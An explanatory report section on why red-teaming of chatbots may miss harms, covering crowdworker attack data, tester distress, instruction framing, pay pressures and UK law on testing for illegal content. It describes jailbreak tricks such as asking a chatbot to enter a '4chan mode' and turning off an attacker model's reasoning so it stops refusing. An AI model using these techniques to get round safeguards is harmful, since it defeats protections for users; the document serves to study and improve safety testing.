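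The researchers made the polite answers by asking a chatbot to add politeness markers. The polite version of the Hearst Castle answer ended by saying that the architect's forgotten role "warrants polite further inquiry", which a student could easily take as a hint that the story was doubtful. If other polite answers contained similar phrases, the students may have been responding to a less confident tone rather than to courtesy. That would agree with Hosking and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing polite answers that sound certain with ones that sound unsure.

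## Why human testers hold back

Raters can't catch violations on topics that testers avoided. There is good evidence that some people find it unpleasant to play a malicious user, but much less that this changes the probes they send. The most detailed record of what a large group of testers sent comes from an Anthropic study that ended a few months before ChatGPT's release.

### Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers

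*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) used 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. Between November 2021 and June 2022, these workers made 38,961 attacks on chatbots of three sizes, each with one of four levels of safety measures. They didn't know which chatbot they were attacking.

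Anthropic instructed workers to get the chatbot to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". It gave them a few optional example topics and encouraged them to choose topics "within their own risk tolerance". It also asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation.

Workers first wrote a short description of the attack they planned. After each message they sent, they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and at the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 per task of five conversations, and Upwork workers $20 an hour.

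The researchers used the choices between replies to train a reward model, which they used to build two of the safer chatbots. A topic that workers avoided was therefore missing from both the training data and the test.

Workers reported success in about 35% of attacks. According to the reward model's scores, chatbots trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got larger, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

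About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging some 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Any reluctance among those 50 would have affected most of the data. Most of the others could have avoided a topic entirely with little visible effect.

### Gaps in the attacks

Reviewers later read a random sample of 1,000 conversations and tagged each with up to two of 20 topics. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse were among the less common.

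Workers may have avoided the most upsetting topics. They were allowed to, though this would still count as self-censorship. But they sent plenty of hate speech and violence, which are also unpleasant, and someone trying to make a chatbot say offensive things may think of insults long before animal abuse. Reviewers could also skip a conversation after a preview. If they skipped the worst ones, the tags would make upsetting topics look rarer than they were. The paper doesn't report how often reviewers skipped conversations.

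Other gaps have different likely causes.

| Gap or weakness in the attacks | Likeliest explanation | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Few attacks on child abuse, sexual exploitation or self-harm | Self-censorship | Workers didn't think of them |
| Any shortage of obvious profanity | Instructions | Self-censorship |
| Many near-identical requests for insults | Pay | Workers knew no better attacks |
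| No attacks involving computer code | Ignorance | The instructions didn't suggest it |
| No attacks telling the chatbot to play a villain | Ignorance | Workers disliked the idea or were in a hurry |

The evidence that pay limits what testers try is fairly strong. Ganguli and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk workers earn more by finishing tasks faster. Some workers used a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another and changing the first letter. The resulting probes weren't necessarily milder, since a template can produce an insult as vile as any other, but they were so similar that a thousand of them test little more than ten would.

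Squeamishness probably doesn't explain the lack of requests for harmful code. The chatbots' training data included Python code, so a worker could have asked for a program to knock a website offline. Few people would find that harder to type than a racist insult. The researchers say they could have mentioned code in the instructions but kept them less prescriptive to encourage creativity.

Anthropic's staff also found successful attacks that the crowdworkers hadn't tried. They asked one chatbot to enter "4chan mode", after a message board known for offensive posts, and it did. Tricks of this kind became widely known only after ChatGPT's release, when people began to share them online. Knowing such tricks does seem to help. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) describes a study by Yu and colleagues in which 92 people tried to get past chatbots' restrictions. Novices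 could do it, but people who thought they knew more about such methods tended to succeed more often.

Anthropic's study can't settle any of these cases. The logs contain the probes workers sent but not the ones they considered and rejected, and the researchers didn't compare workers who chose their topics with workers who were assigned topics.

### Self-rated success

If testers soften their probes, their self-ratings may not show it. A worker who hoped for a mild insult and got one could honestly give the attack 4 out of 4.

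To see how far people agreed about success, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of the 1,000 sampled conversations. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which allows for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The attacker and the three reviewers together had a kappa of 0.32 on the five-point scale. When the researchers counted only ratings of 3 or 4 as success, kappa rose to 0.49. If 35% of ratings were successes, two people would agree by chance about 55% of the time, so a kappa of 0.49 would mean that they agreed about 77% of the time.

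Without the attacker's own rating, kappa on the two-way scale was 0.55. Attackers therefore seem to have judged success a little differently from people who only read the conversation, though kappa doesn't measure whether they were more generous or stricter.

The researchers also tried to account for how harmful each attack was meant to be. They used the reward model to score the workers' descriptions of their plans, and found that differences in these scores didn't change the main comparisons between chatbots. But this check can't detect restraint that all the workers shared, because the comparisons might have looked the same if everyone had asked for something less harmful than they could have. The scores may also be unreliable, since the reward model had learned to score chatbots' replies rather than people's plans.

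### Discomfort with pretended harm

Testers may feel uneasy even though they know a chatbot isn't a victim. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* describes a possible reason. People learn to feel bad about actions that have had bad results, and the feeling can persist when they know the action is harmless. The paper cites Cushman and colleagues' 2012 work for the finding that people feel aversion to pretend harmful acts even when nothing bad follows. Its own example is an actor who has to fire a heavy, realistic prop gun at another actor.

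Most people have learned that using racial slurs or asking how to groom a child brings disgust and punishment. By the same reasoning, a tester might be reluctant to type such things to a machine. That is plausible, but typing to a chatbot is very different from firing a prop gun at a colleague.

An experiment with a computer-generated victim comes a little closer. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) adapted Milgram's studies from the 1960s, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. In the new version, 34 people tested the memory of a virtual woman and gave her a stronger "shock" after each wrong answer. They all knew that neither she nor the shocks were real.

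Twenty-three of the participants could see and hear the woman, who showed increasing pain, demanded to stop, and fell silent near the end. The other 11 saw her only briefly at the start and then received her answers as text, without any protests. Silence counted as a wrong answer, so both groups were supposed to shock her for it.

| | Saw and heard her (23 people) | Text only (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
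| Stopped before the 20th shock | 6 | 0 |
| Said they had wanted to stop | 12 | 1 |
| Typical wait when she first fell silent near the end | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

The difference in how many stopped could be due to chance. Six of the 34 participants stopped, and all six would fall in the larger group about 8% of the time even if the conditions made no difference. The difference in how many wanted to stop is stronger evidence. The researchers left out one participant who stopped after only five shocks, so the count of six may understate people's reluctance.

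The text group showed little reluctance, and it is the more relevant group because red-teamers mostly communicate through text. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, emphasise that even this group showed physical signs of stress. Its average heart rate rose from 78 to 82 beats per minute when the task began, but was back to 79 by the end. Among people who could see and hear the woman, the average kept rising, from 70 to 74 and then 78.

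The comparison is also hard to interpret because the text group received no protests. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what would have happened if the woman had objected in writing. A chatbot can object this way, for example by telling a tester that a request is cruel. Testers of systems that produce voices or realistic images may react more like the participants who saw and heard her.

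### Complying while softening the test

People can follow instructions while quietly undermining them. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues, 2018) describes another virtual version of Milgram's experiment, in which 40 male students read lists of words to a virtual man and had to shock him if he failed to pick the right word. Their screens showed the right word in capitals, so the researchers had another 20 men read the same lists with no virtual man present, to see how much emphasis the capitals alone produced.

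Students facing the virtual man stressed the correct word about 2 to 3 decibels more than the comparison group did, seemingly to give him hints. Only six of the 40 stopped early, so a record of the shocks alone would have shown most of them obeying.

This is the closest laboratory parallel to a softened probe, because a tester can send the required number of messages on the required topic but make each one a little easier for the model to handle. However, the comparison group was about five years older on average, and the researchers tested it afterwards instead of randomly assigning people to it, so something else may explain some of the difference.

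Believing in the purpose of the experiment didn't stop people from helping. The researchers asked half of the 40 students to write about the value of science, which made them identify with it more strongly. These students hesitated longer before the last shocks and probably gave stronger hints, though evidence for the hints was weak. They also reported less stress. If testers behave the same way, a committed and cheerful tester could still be softening probes.

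Other simulations suggest that discomfort doesn't always make people hold back. In *Virtual Morality*, acting out a moral dilemma raised people's heart rates by 5.6 beats per minute, while judging the same sort of dilemma raised them by only 1.5. Yet in *Simulating Moral Actions*, people who acted out a dilemma were more willing to cause harm for a greater good than people who only gave an opinion. A tester who thinks an ugly probe today will prevent real abuse later might reason the same way and send it.

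### The strain of playing a malicious user

Red-teaming differs from a single laboratory session because testers do it repeatedly and have to invent the harm themselves. Pendse and colleagues describe a cycle in which testers play a malicious user, imagine the damage that person could do, document the model's output and start again. They compare this to acting and report that some actors had nightmares about their characters' traumas or confused the characters' thoughts with their own.

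Pendse and colleagues collected no new data. Their main evidence about testers comes from interviews by Zhang and colleagues, in which red-teamers reported guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger. Some also described moral injury, lasting distress from doing or witnessing something that violates one's values. One worker spoke of "scarring their brain for money". Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who have done red-teaming, wrote in the *Boston Globe* in 2024 that the work takes "a deep emotional toll".

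In the interviews, the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they felt about themselves, which suggests a reason to hold back. Gillespie and colleagues quote a tester's suggested motto for the job: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Anyone who takes that as a judgement on their character has a reason to do the job less well. The interviews show that some testers suffer, but not how many do or whether they send milder probes as a result. A distressed tester might instead quit, take more breaks or carry on as before.

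Testers' employment may affect whether they refuse a task or soften their probes. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request, and that confidentiality agreements can keep them from complaining in public. Crowdworkers who dislike a topic can usually drop the task and lose only the pay. An employee who can't openly refuse may find it easier to quietly send something milder. If so, permanent staff would soften probes more often than crowdworkers and refuse less often, but nobody has compared the two groups.

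Testers may be uncomfortable even if they don't ask for help. Gillespie and colleagues make this point about events that organisers called safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists. Stigma or fear of losing work could have kept testers from seeing them. A button for skipping upsetting topics could go unused for the same reasons.

Reluctance may also fade with experience. Social media moderators seem to become emotionally numb to harmful posts, according to research that Pendse and colleagues cite. If this happens to red-teamers, experienced ones may write harsher probes than beginners. They may also come to see harmful replies as ordinary and mark them too leniently, which matters when the same person writes the probe and judges the reply.

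### Topics that practitioners leave out

Practitioners who assemble sets of probes have given other reasons for omitting topics. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, including the one who thought fake celebrity news was less serious than illegal advice and the one who deleted copyright requests because of their labels. Another interviewee was building probes about social stigmas. That person's team asked people about stigmas and read earlier papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. The team could easily have dropped a stigma that matters mainly in India or Nigeria.

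Many omissions came from earlier sets of probes. Practitioners reused well-known collections because few others existed or because they wanted to compare their results with published ones, and they usually accepted the collections' categories. One practitioner found that a collection with more than 100 labelled harmful actions consisted mostly of the same few actions in different words. Someone who inherits such a gap hasn't censored anything, because they never decided to leave the topic out.

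Testers may also leave out requests when they are unsure what counts as harmful. A researcher working abroad struggled to judge requests about smoking cannabis because the law there differed from the law at home. A practitioner in that position might omit such requests to avoid an argument about the results.

These explanations concern severity, labels and convenience rather than disgust, which is some evidence against squeamishness as the main cause of gaps in research collections. This evidence is weaker for people who type probes by hand all day, because many of the practitioners worked with existing collections or used models to generate probes, and so had less direct contact with the words. People may also give an interviewer a technical reason for dropping a topic rather than admit that it upset them.

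### Testers who enjoy the work

Ganguli and colleagues report that their crowdworkers enjoyed attacking the chatbots and had no significant negative emotions. They base this on surveys and informal feedback but give no figures for the attackers.

They do give figures for the people who reviewed the conversations afterwards. Fifteen reviewers returned 49 questionnaires, rating ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The averages were 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for ashamed and 0.24 for afraid, compared with 1.73 for attentive and 0.92 for inspired. One reviewer wrote, "These tasks are so fun". But the reviewers could skip conversations, had a group chat for support and didn't have to invent harmful requests, so their answers can't substitute for those of the attackers.

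Even if the attackers enjoyed themselves, this wouldn't show that they covered the difficult topics. They were free to choose their topics, so someone upset by child abuse could avoid the subject, stick to insults and truthfully report having a good time. The attackers' low distress may partly result from self-censorship.

In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who had sought out the challenge of attacking language models. They included software engineers, researchers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Most did it out of curiosity or for fun, and some also hoped to reduce harm. They shared their tricks with each other and often talked about models as fortresses with walls to get around. Inie and colleagues identified 35 separate techniques in the interviews, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people in general are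 timid about attacking chatbots.

People can enjoy breaking into a model without wanting to see anything vile. Inie and colleagues mention HackAPrompt, a competition in which the goal was nearly always to make a model print "I have been PWNED". Competitors needed ingenuity but never had to ask for anything cruel. One of the interviewees described trying to make a model produce something "weird but not necessarily distasteful". A tester who loves puzzles may explore clever tricks thoroughly but neglect the ugliest topics, or the easy ones because they are boring.

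One interviewee was also concerned about appearances and, after talking about wanting to "subjugate" AI agents, asked the researchers not to attach a name to the remark. This was in an interview rather than a probe, but a tester whose employer can read every message might similarly hesitate over what to type.

### Who volunteers and who stays

People who enjoy red-teaming are easier to find than people who don't. Inie and colleagues first approached the people who posted most online about attacking language models, then asked them to suggest others, so they probably missed anyone who had tried it once and hated it. Only four of the twelve people they approached who weren't men agreed to an interview, so the sample may also miss reasons for reluctance that are more common among women.

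Selection continues after people are hired. Suppose a company recruits 300 testers, and half of them find the work distressing and leave after writing ten attacks each. The other half don't mind it and write 100 each. The testers who left wrote 1,500 of the 16,500 attacks, about 9%. A survey at the end of the project will reach mostly people who were happy to stay.

Something like this may have happened in Anthropic's study, where a small group did most of the work. But people also leave crowdwork for other reasons, such as boredom or better pay elsewhere, and Ganguli and colleagues don't report why the less active workers stopped. They checked whether especially prolific or skilled workers had distorted the comparisons between chatbots, and found that the main results held.

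The company may benefit when reluctant testers leave, because those who remain are likely to be bolder. Their departure becomes a problem if the company uses the remaining testers' answers to predict how new recruits will behave, or if those who leave know the most about a topic. For example, someone who has been stalked may know which questions a stalker would ask a chatbot but be the least willing to type them.

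### A test of self-censorship

None of these studies compared the probes testers sent with the harshest probes they could have sent. An experiment would have to make that comparison while keeping knowledge, pay and instructions the same for all testers.

Researchers could pay testers by the hour, give them all the same list of probes, ranging from mild to severe, and ask each to choose the ones that would best reveal the model's weaknesses. A randomly selected half would type their chosen probes in full, while the others would only click on them. Everyone would have read the severe probes, so ignorance couldn't explain a decision not to send them. If the testers who typed chose milder probes than those who clicked, the most likely explanation would be discomfort with writing the words, though the researchers would need to keep the probes short to rule out laziness.

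A third group would receive the severe probes as assignments, with the option to decline and give a reason in private. This would show how much testers avoid when they have to decline explicitly. The researchers would count dropouts in their original group, since the results would otherwise exclude the most reluctant testers.

If 75% of testers who click choose a severe probe first, compared with 60% of those who type, the experiment would need about 150 testers in each group to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 300 is slightly fewer than Anthropic recruited in 2022.

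## Instructions, pay and law as limits on testing

Even a tester willing to send the harshest probes works within limits that other people set. Organisers write the instructions, employers decide which work to pay for, and companies and governments can punish some kinds of testing. Any of these limits can leave the same gap in a test as a tester's own squeamishness.

### What organisers tell testers

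Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 with automated ones. They found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Some concern the text, such as its length, how precisely it names a risk, and whether it gives examples or defines harm. Others concern the conditions of the work, such as time limits, pay, the expertise required and how organisers score the results.

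Organisers often tell an AI attacker that no ethical or legal rules apply to it, because its safety training might otherwise interfere. They more often give human testers a list of things to avoid. In one exercise, testers were not allowed to carry out destructive actions but had to report whether they could have done so, which prevents damage without losing the finding.

Other rules limit testing more. Meta once limited testers to 30 words per message, which left little room for requests that need a long story around them. One competition gave no points to attacks that took more than a set number of turns. This gave competitors a reason to avoid long conversations, even though some violations appear only after several messages.

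It is hard to tell how common such limits are. An appendix to the review lists 16 human exercises that left testers' methods unrestricted and four that restricted them. But at least two of the 16 did set limits. Meta's exercise had the 30-word cap, and Anthropic's 2022 exercise asked crowdworkers to keep to one topic per conversation. The review also relies on public reports, some of which mention red-teaming but don't describe the instructions.

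### Changing only the instructions

Feffer and colleagues then ran simulations to see whether different instructions produce different results. They started with five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each set to target one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of precision. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the next named loss of life, and the most precise also emphasized instructions for making the poison ricin.

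5 sets × 3 kinds of harm × 3 levels of precision = 45 instruction variants

45 variants × 100 attacks × 5 target models = 22,500 attacks

No people took part as testers. One AI model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote all the attacks in the main experiment, and another, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the replies from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more counted as a success. Some responses failed for technical reasons, which left 20,812 to analyse.

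| Kind of harm | Broadest instructions | Narrower | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, the attacks succeeded more often with the broadest and the most precise instructions than with those in between. But Feffer and colleagues point out that the rise with the most precise instructions came entirely from attacks involving psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, the success rate fell each time the instructions became more precise.

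That fall may mean that precise instructions set a harder test, not a worse one. An attacker looking for any physical harm can settle for whatever is easiest to get from the target model, while an attacker looking for ricin instructions has to try a subject that developers guard closely. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the openly available targets, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broadest instructions and 5.3% with the most precise. A company worried about poisons learns more from the 5.3%, even though the broad instructions would give it a longer list of failures. The success rate doesn't reflect this because it counts mild and grave violations equally.

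Attack success rates also varied with the other features of the instructions. Attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time with short instructions, 14.9% with medium ones and 19.2% with long ones. The rate was 21.7% when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they didn't. It was 15.1% when they included definitions of harm and 18.7% when they didn't. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may set off a refusal.

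The evidence on these features is weaker because the researchers didn't assign them. The examples and definitions came with the original five sets, and the averages imply that only two sets had examples and only two had definitions. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that those sets differed from the others in many ways. Even if the two sets with examples were the most successful of the five, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten. The result for length is also unstable, since short instructions did better than long ones once the analysis adjusted for the other features. This evidence is too weak to justify deleting the definitions of harm from an instruction sheet, especially as people who mark the results need to know what counts as a violation.

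Feffer and colleagues also compared how much the instructions and the model under test affected success. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. From a success rate of 17%, the first change would raise the rate to about 20% and the second to about 21%. The researchers conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model.

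That conclusion depends on the models they chose. All five had openly available weights, and three came from one developer, Mistral. A wider range would probably have made the choice of model matter more. The kind of harm is also the subject of the test, not part of its wording, and models can't be expected to resist attacks equally well on every subject. Precision, length, examples and definitions together explained only about 6% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded.

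The instructions had similar effects when the researchers added a leading commercial model, which they don't name. Its attacks succeeded more often than GLM-4.7-Flash's, and it resisted attacks better than the open models did.

### Would people respond in the same way?

AI attackers don't get bored, don't need the money and don't worry about what an employer will think of their messages, but their safety training can make them refuse to write attacks. GLM-4.7-Flash refused when its reasoning mode was on, so the researchers turned that mode off. A definition of harm might lower an AI attacker's success by making refusals more likely, but it might help a human tester by making it clear that the employer wants offensive test messages.

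Research on creativity suggests that instructions may affect people too. Feffer and colleagues cite a 1957 study in which telling people to "be creative" helped them come up with ideas. They also cite later work suggesting that the effect depends on the rest of the instructions. Anthropic's crowdworkers sent many near-identical attacks in 2022 despite being told to be creative.

Feffer and colleagues say their simulations can't replace research with people, which they hope to encourage. A human study could randomly assign testers instructions that differ in only one respect, such as whether they contain an example. That would separate the effect of examples from the effects of the other differences among the five original sets of instructions.

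In the meantime, they recommend that organisers publish their instructions with their results, or describe them along the 13 dimensions if the full text could help an attacker. This would take little effort. They also call a success rate without its instructions "uninterpretable", a strong word that the results for GLM-5.2 partly justify. Two companies could test that model for physical harm with the same attacker and judge but different instructions, and report success rates that differ by a factor of nearly three.

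### Deadlines, rejected work and accuracy scores

Employers also influence what testers and raters do through pay and supervision. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them. Most of its evidence concerns rating and similar work rather than red-teaming. The two groups recruited people through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted those with complaints, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general. The individual accounts are more useful because they explain how particular pay rules work.

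Many employers set an expected time for each task. Of the 69% of respondents who had such a target, more than half said it was often too short to do the work accurately. One person who checked videos for the outsourcing company Telus described spending ten minutes on a video and being paid for five. A rater in that position has a reason to skim, which leads to missed errors. Some respondents skipped tasks or passed them on when the time was too short, and a third did so every week. If they mostly skipped long or complicated outputs, the ratings would cover too large a share of easy ones.

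A former worker who did red-teaming for Outlier, a platform for AI training work, said they had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing for that time if it didn't.

This rule gives testers a strong reason to find some violation and no reward for gentle probes, but it also encourages them to choose the easiest topic and call a doubtful reply a success. It could also make a model look more dangerous than it is if the company keeps no record of expired tasks. For example, if ten testers each spent two hours on a model and four broke it, the data would contain only four attempts, all successful. A flat hourly rate would remove these problems, though some testers might try less hard.

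Accuracy scores pressure raters to agree with whoever checks their work. A worker in the survey said the contractor GlobalLogic expected 97% accuracy under guidance that didn't cover the range of AI responses raters had to judge. Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that the company's content moderators had the same target and weren't allowed to ask each other too many questions.

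Suppose an employer measures accuracy by comparing a rater's marks with a set of approved answers. A careful rater disagrees with five out of 100 approved answers, perhaps because they involve cases like the family phone plan, and so scores 95% and misses the 97% target. To reach it, the rater has to give the approved answer in at least two cases while believing it is wrong. The company then sees more agreement than there really is.

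Whether this makes a model look safer depends on the approved answers. Lenient answers will push strict raters towards leniency, while strict answers will push lenient raters towards strictness, which may be what the company wants. The target does the most damage when raters don't know what the approved answers are and have to guess. In the survey, 86% of respondents said the standards for staying in good standing were somewhat or very unclear.

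Appeals could correct a bad approved answer, but they take time. The former Outlier worker, a business expert, recalled being marked down by a reviewer who had no expertise in business. Managers told workers that "it's a numbers game" and preferred them to raise their average by doing more tasks rather than appeal. Another worker said that platforms often rejected work without giving a reason, which left workers no way to improve.

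Workers whose answers are rejected can lose more than the payment for one task. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, customers can refuse to pay for work and can limit future tasks to people with a high approval rate. Platforms can also suspend workers. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and most of them received no pay during the suspension. Someone who depends on the income may reasonably decide that an unusual but correct answer isn't worth the risk.

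Pressure to give an answer can also lead raters to score material they don't understand. Google used to encourage its contracted raters to skip specialised material they lacked the expertise to judge. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it changed this policy in late 2024 and encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. A rater without medical training might then approve an answer about a drug because the grammar and layout are good. That rating would look like any other unless the form let the rater say which parts they had judged.

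### Raters who speak up

Raters who think a test is too soft may also hesitate to say so. In January 2025, Ricardo Levario, who led a team of Google's contracted raters at GlobalLogic, helped distribute a union survey about pay and working conditions. Two weeks later the company banned using its social channels during working hours. Fraizer reports that Levario then filed a whistleblower complaint with GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi, and lost his job the following Monday, a few hours after the head of human resources replied. Levario told Fortune (2025) that workers who pushed for better conditions were "intimidated or fired".

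Later in 2025, GlobalLogic and other contractors laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products. Goreja (2025), relaying a report in WIRED, says many of the workers linked the layoffs to their efforts to raise concerns. GlobalLogic declined to comment on Fraizer's story, and Google said Hitachi was responsible for the conditions of its employees.

These disputes were about pay, job security and the right to organise, not how raters marked harmful answers. A company might punish union activity and still welcome a report that its rubric is too lenient. But a worker who has seen colleagues lose their jobs after complaining can't easily know which complaints are safe.

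Workers have similar doubts about refusing upsetting material. In the survey, 70% said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most workers said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their jobs if they refused to sign. Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic rater, declined to sign such a form and told Fraizer that the company seemed to let the matter drop. The formal rule may therefore be less strict than workers fear, but someone who is afraid to refuse may rush the work and do it carelessly.

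None of this evidence compares ratings given under different pay rules. A company could test the effect of pay by giving the same outputs to two groups of raters, one paid for each approved task and the other by the hour. For now, the best experimental evidence on whether an evaluator's pay affects the results comes from another field.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial of 473 factories.

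Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. This is hard to explain by poor equipment or lack of skill, because faulty instruments would produce errors in both directions.

In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favourable report.

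The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund, the repeat measurements or the bonus. A company that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller benefit.

The trial is relevant to red-teaming because AI companies usually choose and pay the people who test their models. A testing firm that wants another contract has some reason not to embarrass its customer. But an AI company may want to find every fault before release, since a fault that users discover later could harm it much more, whereas a factory owner in Gujarat had no similar reason to want a bad report. The comparison is therefore closest when an outside firm's results go to regulators or the public, or when a bad result would delay a profitable launch.

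Auditors in Gujarat also measured a physical quantity that someone else could measure again. An independent team can repeat a red-teaming exercise, but two honest teams may disagree about whether a reply is harmful. A bonus for "accuracy" would then reward agreement with whoever wrote the approved answers, a problem that raters with a 97% target already face.

### Terms of service and outside testers

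Testers who don't work for the company avoid some of these conflicts of interest, but they usually need its permission. A company's terms of service typically forbid users from trying to bypass its model's safeguards, as red-teamers do. The company can close the accounts of users who break the terms, and it may be able to sue them.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these threats discourage useful research. They asked companies to promise two safe harbours, one legal and one technical. The legal one would protect researchers from lawsuits over good-faith testing that follows rules on responsible disclosure. The technical one would protect them from losing their accounts, for example by letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, or by giving suspended researchers an independent appeal.

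The technical promise is harder to keep. A company's automated systems may receive the same message from a researcher and from someone who wants a weapon, and anyone can claim to be a researcher. If the company exempts everyone who does, criminals have an easy excuse. Vetting solves much of this problem, but it favours people at well-known institutions over the independent hobbyists who discovered many early ways around chatbots' restrictions.

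The need for permission still limits published research. For their 2026 simulations, Feffer and colleagues emailed several companies for permission to attack their closed models. None replied, although four of the researchers worked at Google, so the team left those models out. It also had to exclude various open models whose licences prohibit this kind of testing. It did have authorised access to one family of commercial models.

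Other researchers may go ahead without asking, so we can't tell from this one case how often contracts prevent testing. But careful researchers are more likely than criminals to respect a prohibition, so outsiders may publish the most about models with permissive licences. A closed model may then seem to have a better record partly because fewer independent researchers have reported attacking it.

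### When a successful probe could be a crime

A company that promises not to sue a tester still can't give them permission to break the criminal law. This matters most for sexual images of children. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that it is illegal in the UK to make, possess or distribute such images even if an AI model generated them. Someone who asks a model for an illegal image to check that it refuses may therefore commit a crime if the model produces one.

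Text can create a similar risk, because UK law also prohibits possessing any item that contains advice about sexually abusing children. A tester who asks a chatbot how to groom a child and saves the answer as evidence that its safeguards failed might possess such an item.

In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, acknowledged that the law either blocked companies from testing whether their models could produce this material or exposed them to "significant legal risk". As a result, developers couldn't identify when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

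The government responded with a technology testing defence, which became part of the Crime and Policing Act. The Act allows the Secretary of State to make regulations giving testers a defence to specified offences. The original plan covered only child sexual abuse images, but the government extended it to include extreme pornography, intimate images made without the subject's consent, and advice on grooming. The provisions apply throughout the UK.

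The defence is for people whom the Secretary of State has authorised. Hanson described it as a defence for "authorised persons" when introducing the amendments in the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). An independent researcher with good intentions but no authorisation couldn't use it. A crowdworker who took on a red-teaming task for a company that had never applied for authorisation presumably couldn't either.

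The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but it didn't immediately protect any tester. Under section 255, most of its provisions take effect only on a date the government sets. Only certain provisions began on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF. The testing defence also needs its own regulations, which both Houses must first approve under the draft affirmative procedure, according to a memorandum on the UK Parliament website. Even when those regulations are in force, a company can't rely on the defence until the Secretary of State authorises it to test. The government's May 2026 factsheet referred to permitting "relevant organisations" to test but named none.

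The same Act makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI tool designed or adapted to generate sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. In August 2026, Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed this offence as not yet in force. The offence has defences for the security services, the communications regulator Ofcom and anyone who can prove they acted to prevent or investigate crime. A safety researcher could try to argue that testing prevents crime, but would have to do so as a defendant. Authorisation under the testing defence would offer more certainty, and the government says such authorisation could allow organisations to hold these tools to study their capabilities.

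Without authorisation, a developer can still test lawful requests, such as whether an image model refuses to produce adult pornography. But a model that refuses those requests might not refuse an illegal one. The legal limit makes the test milder, even if the testers would have been willing to do more. The developer should report that it didn't test for illegal images directly, since readers could otherwise mistake a list with no violations for evidence that the safeguards work.

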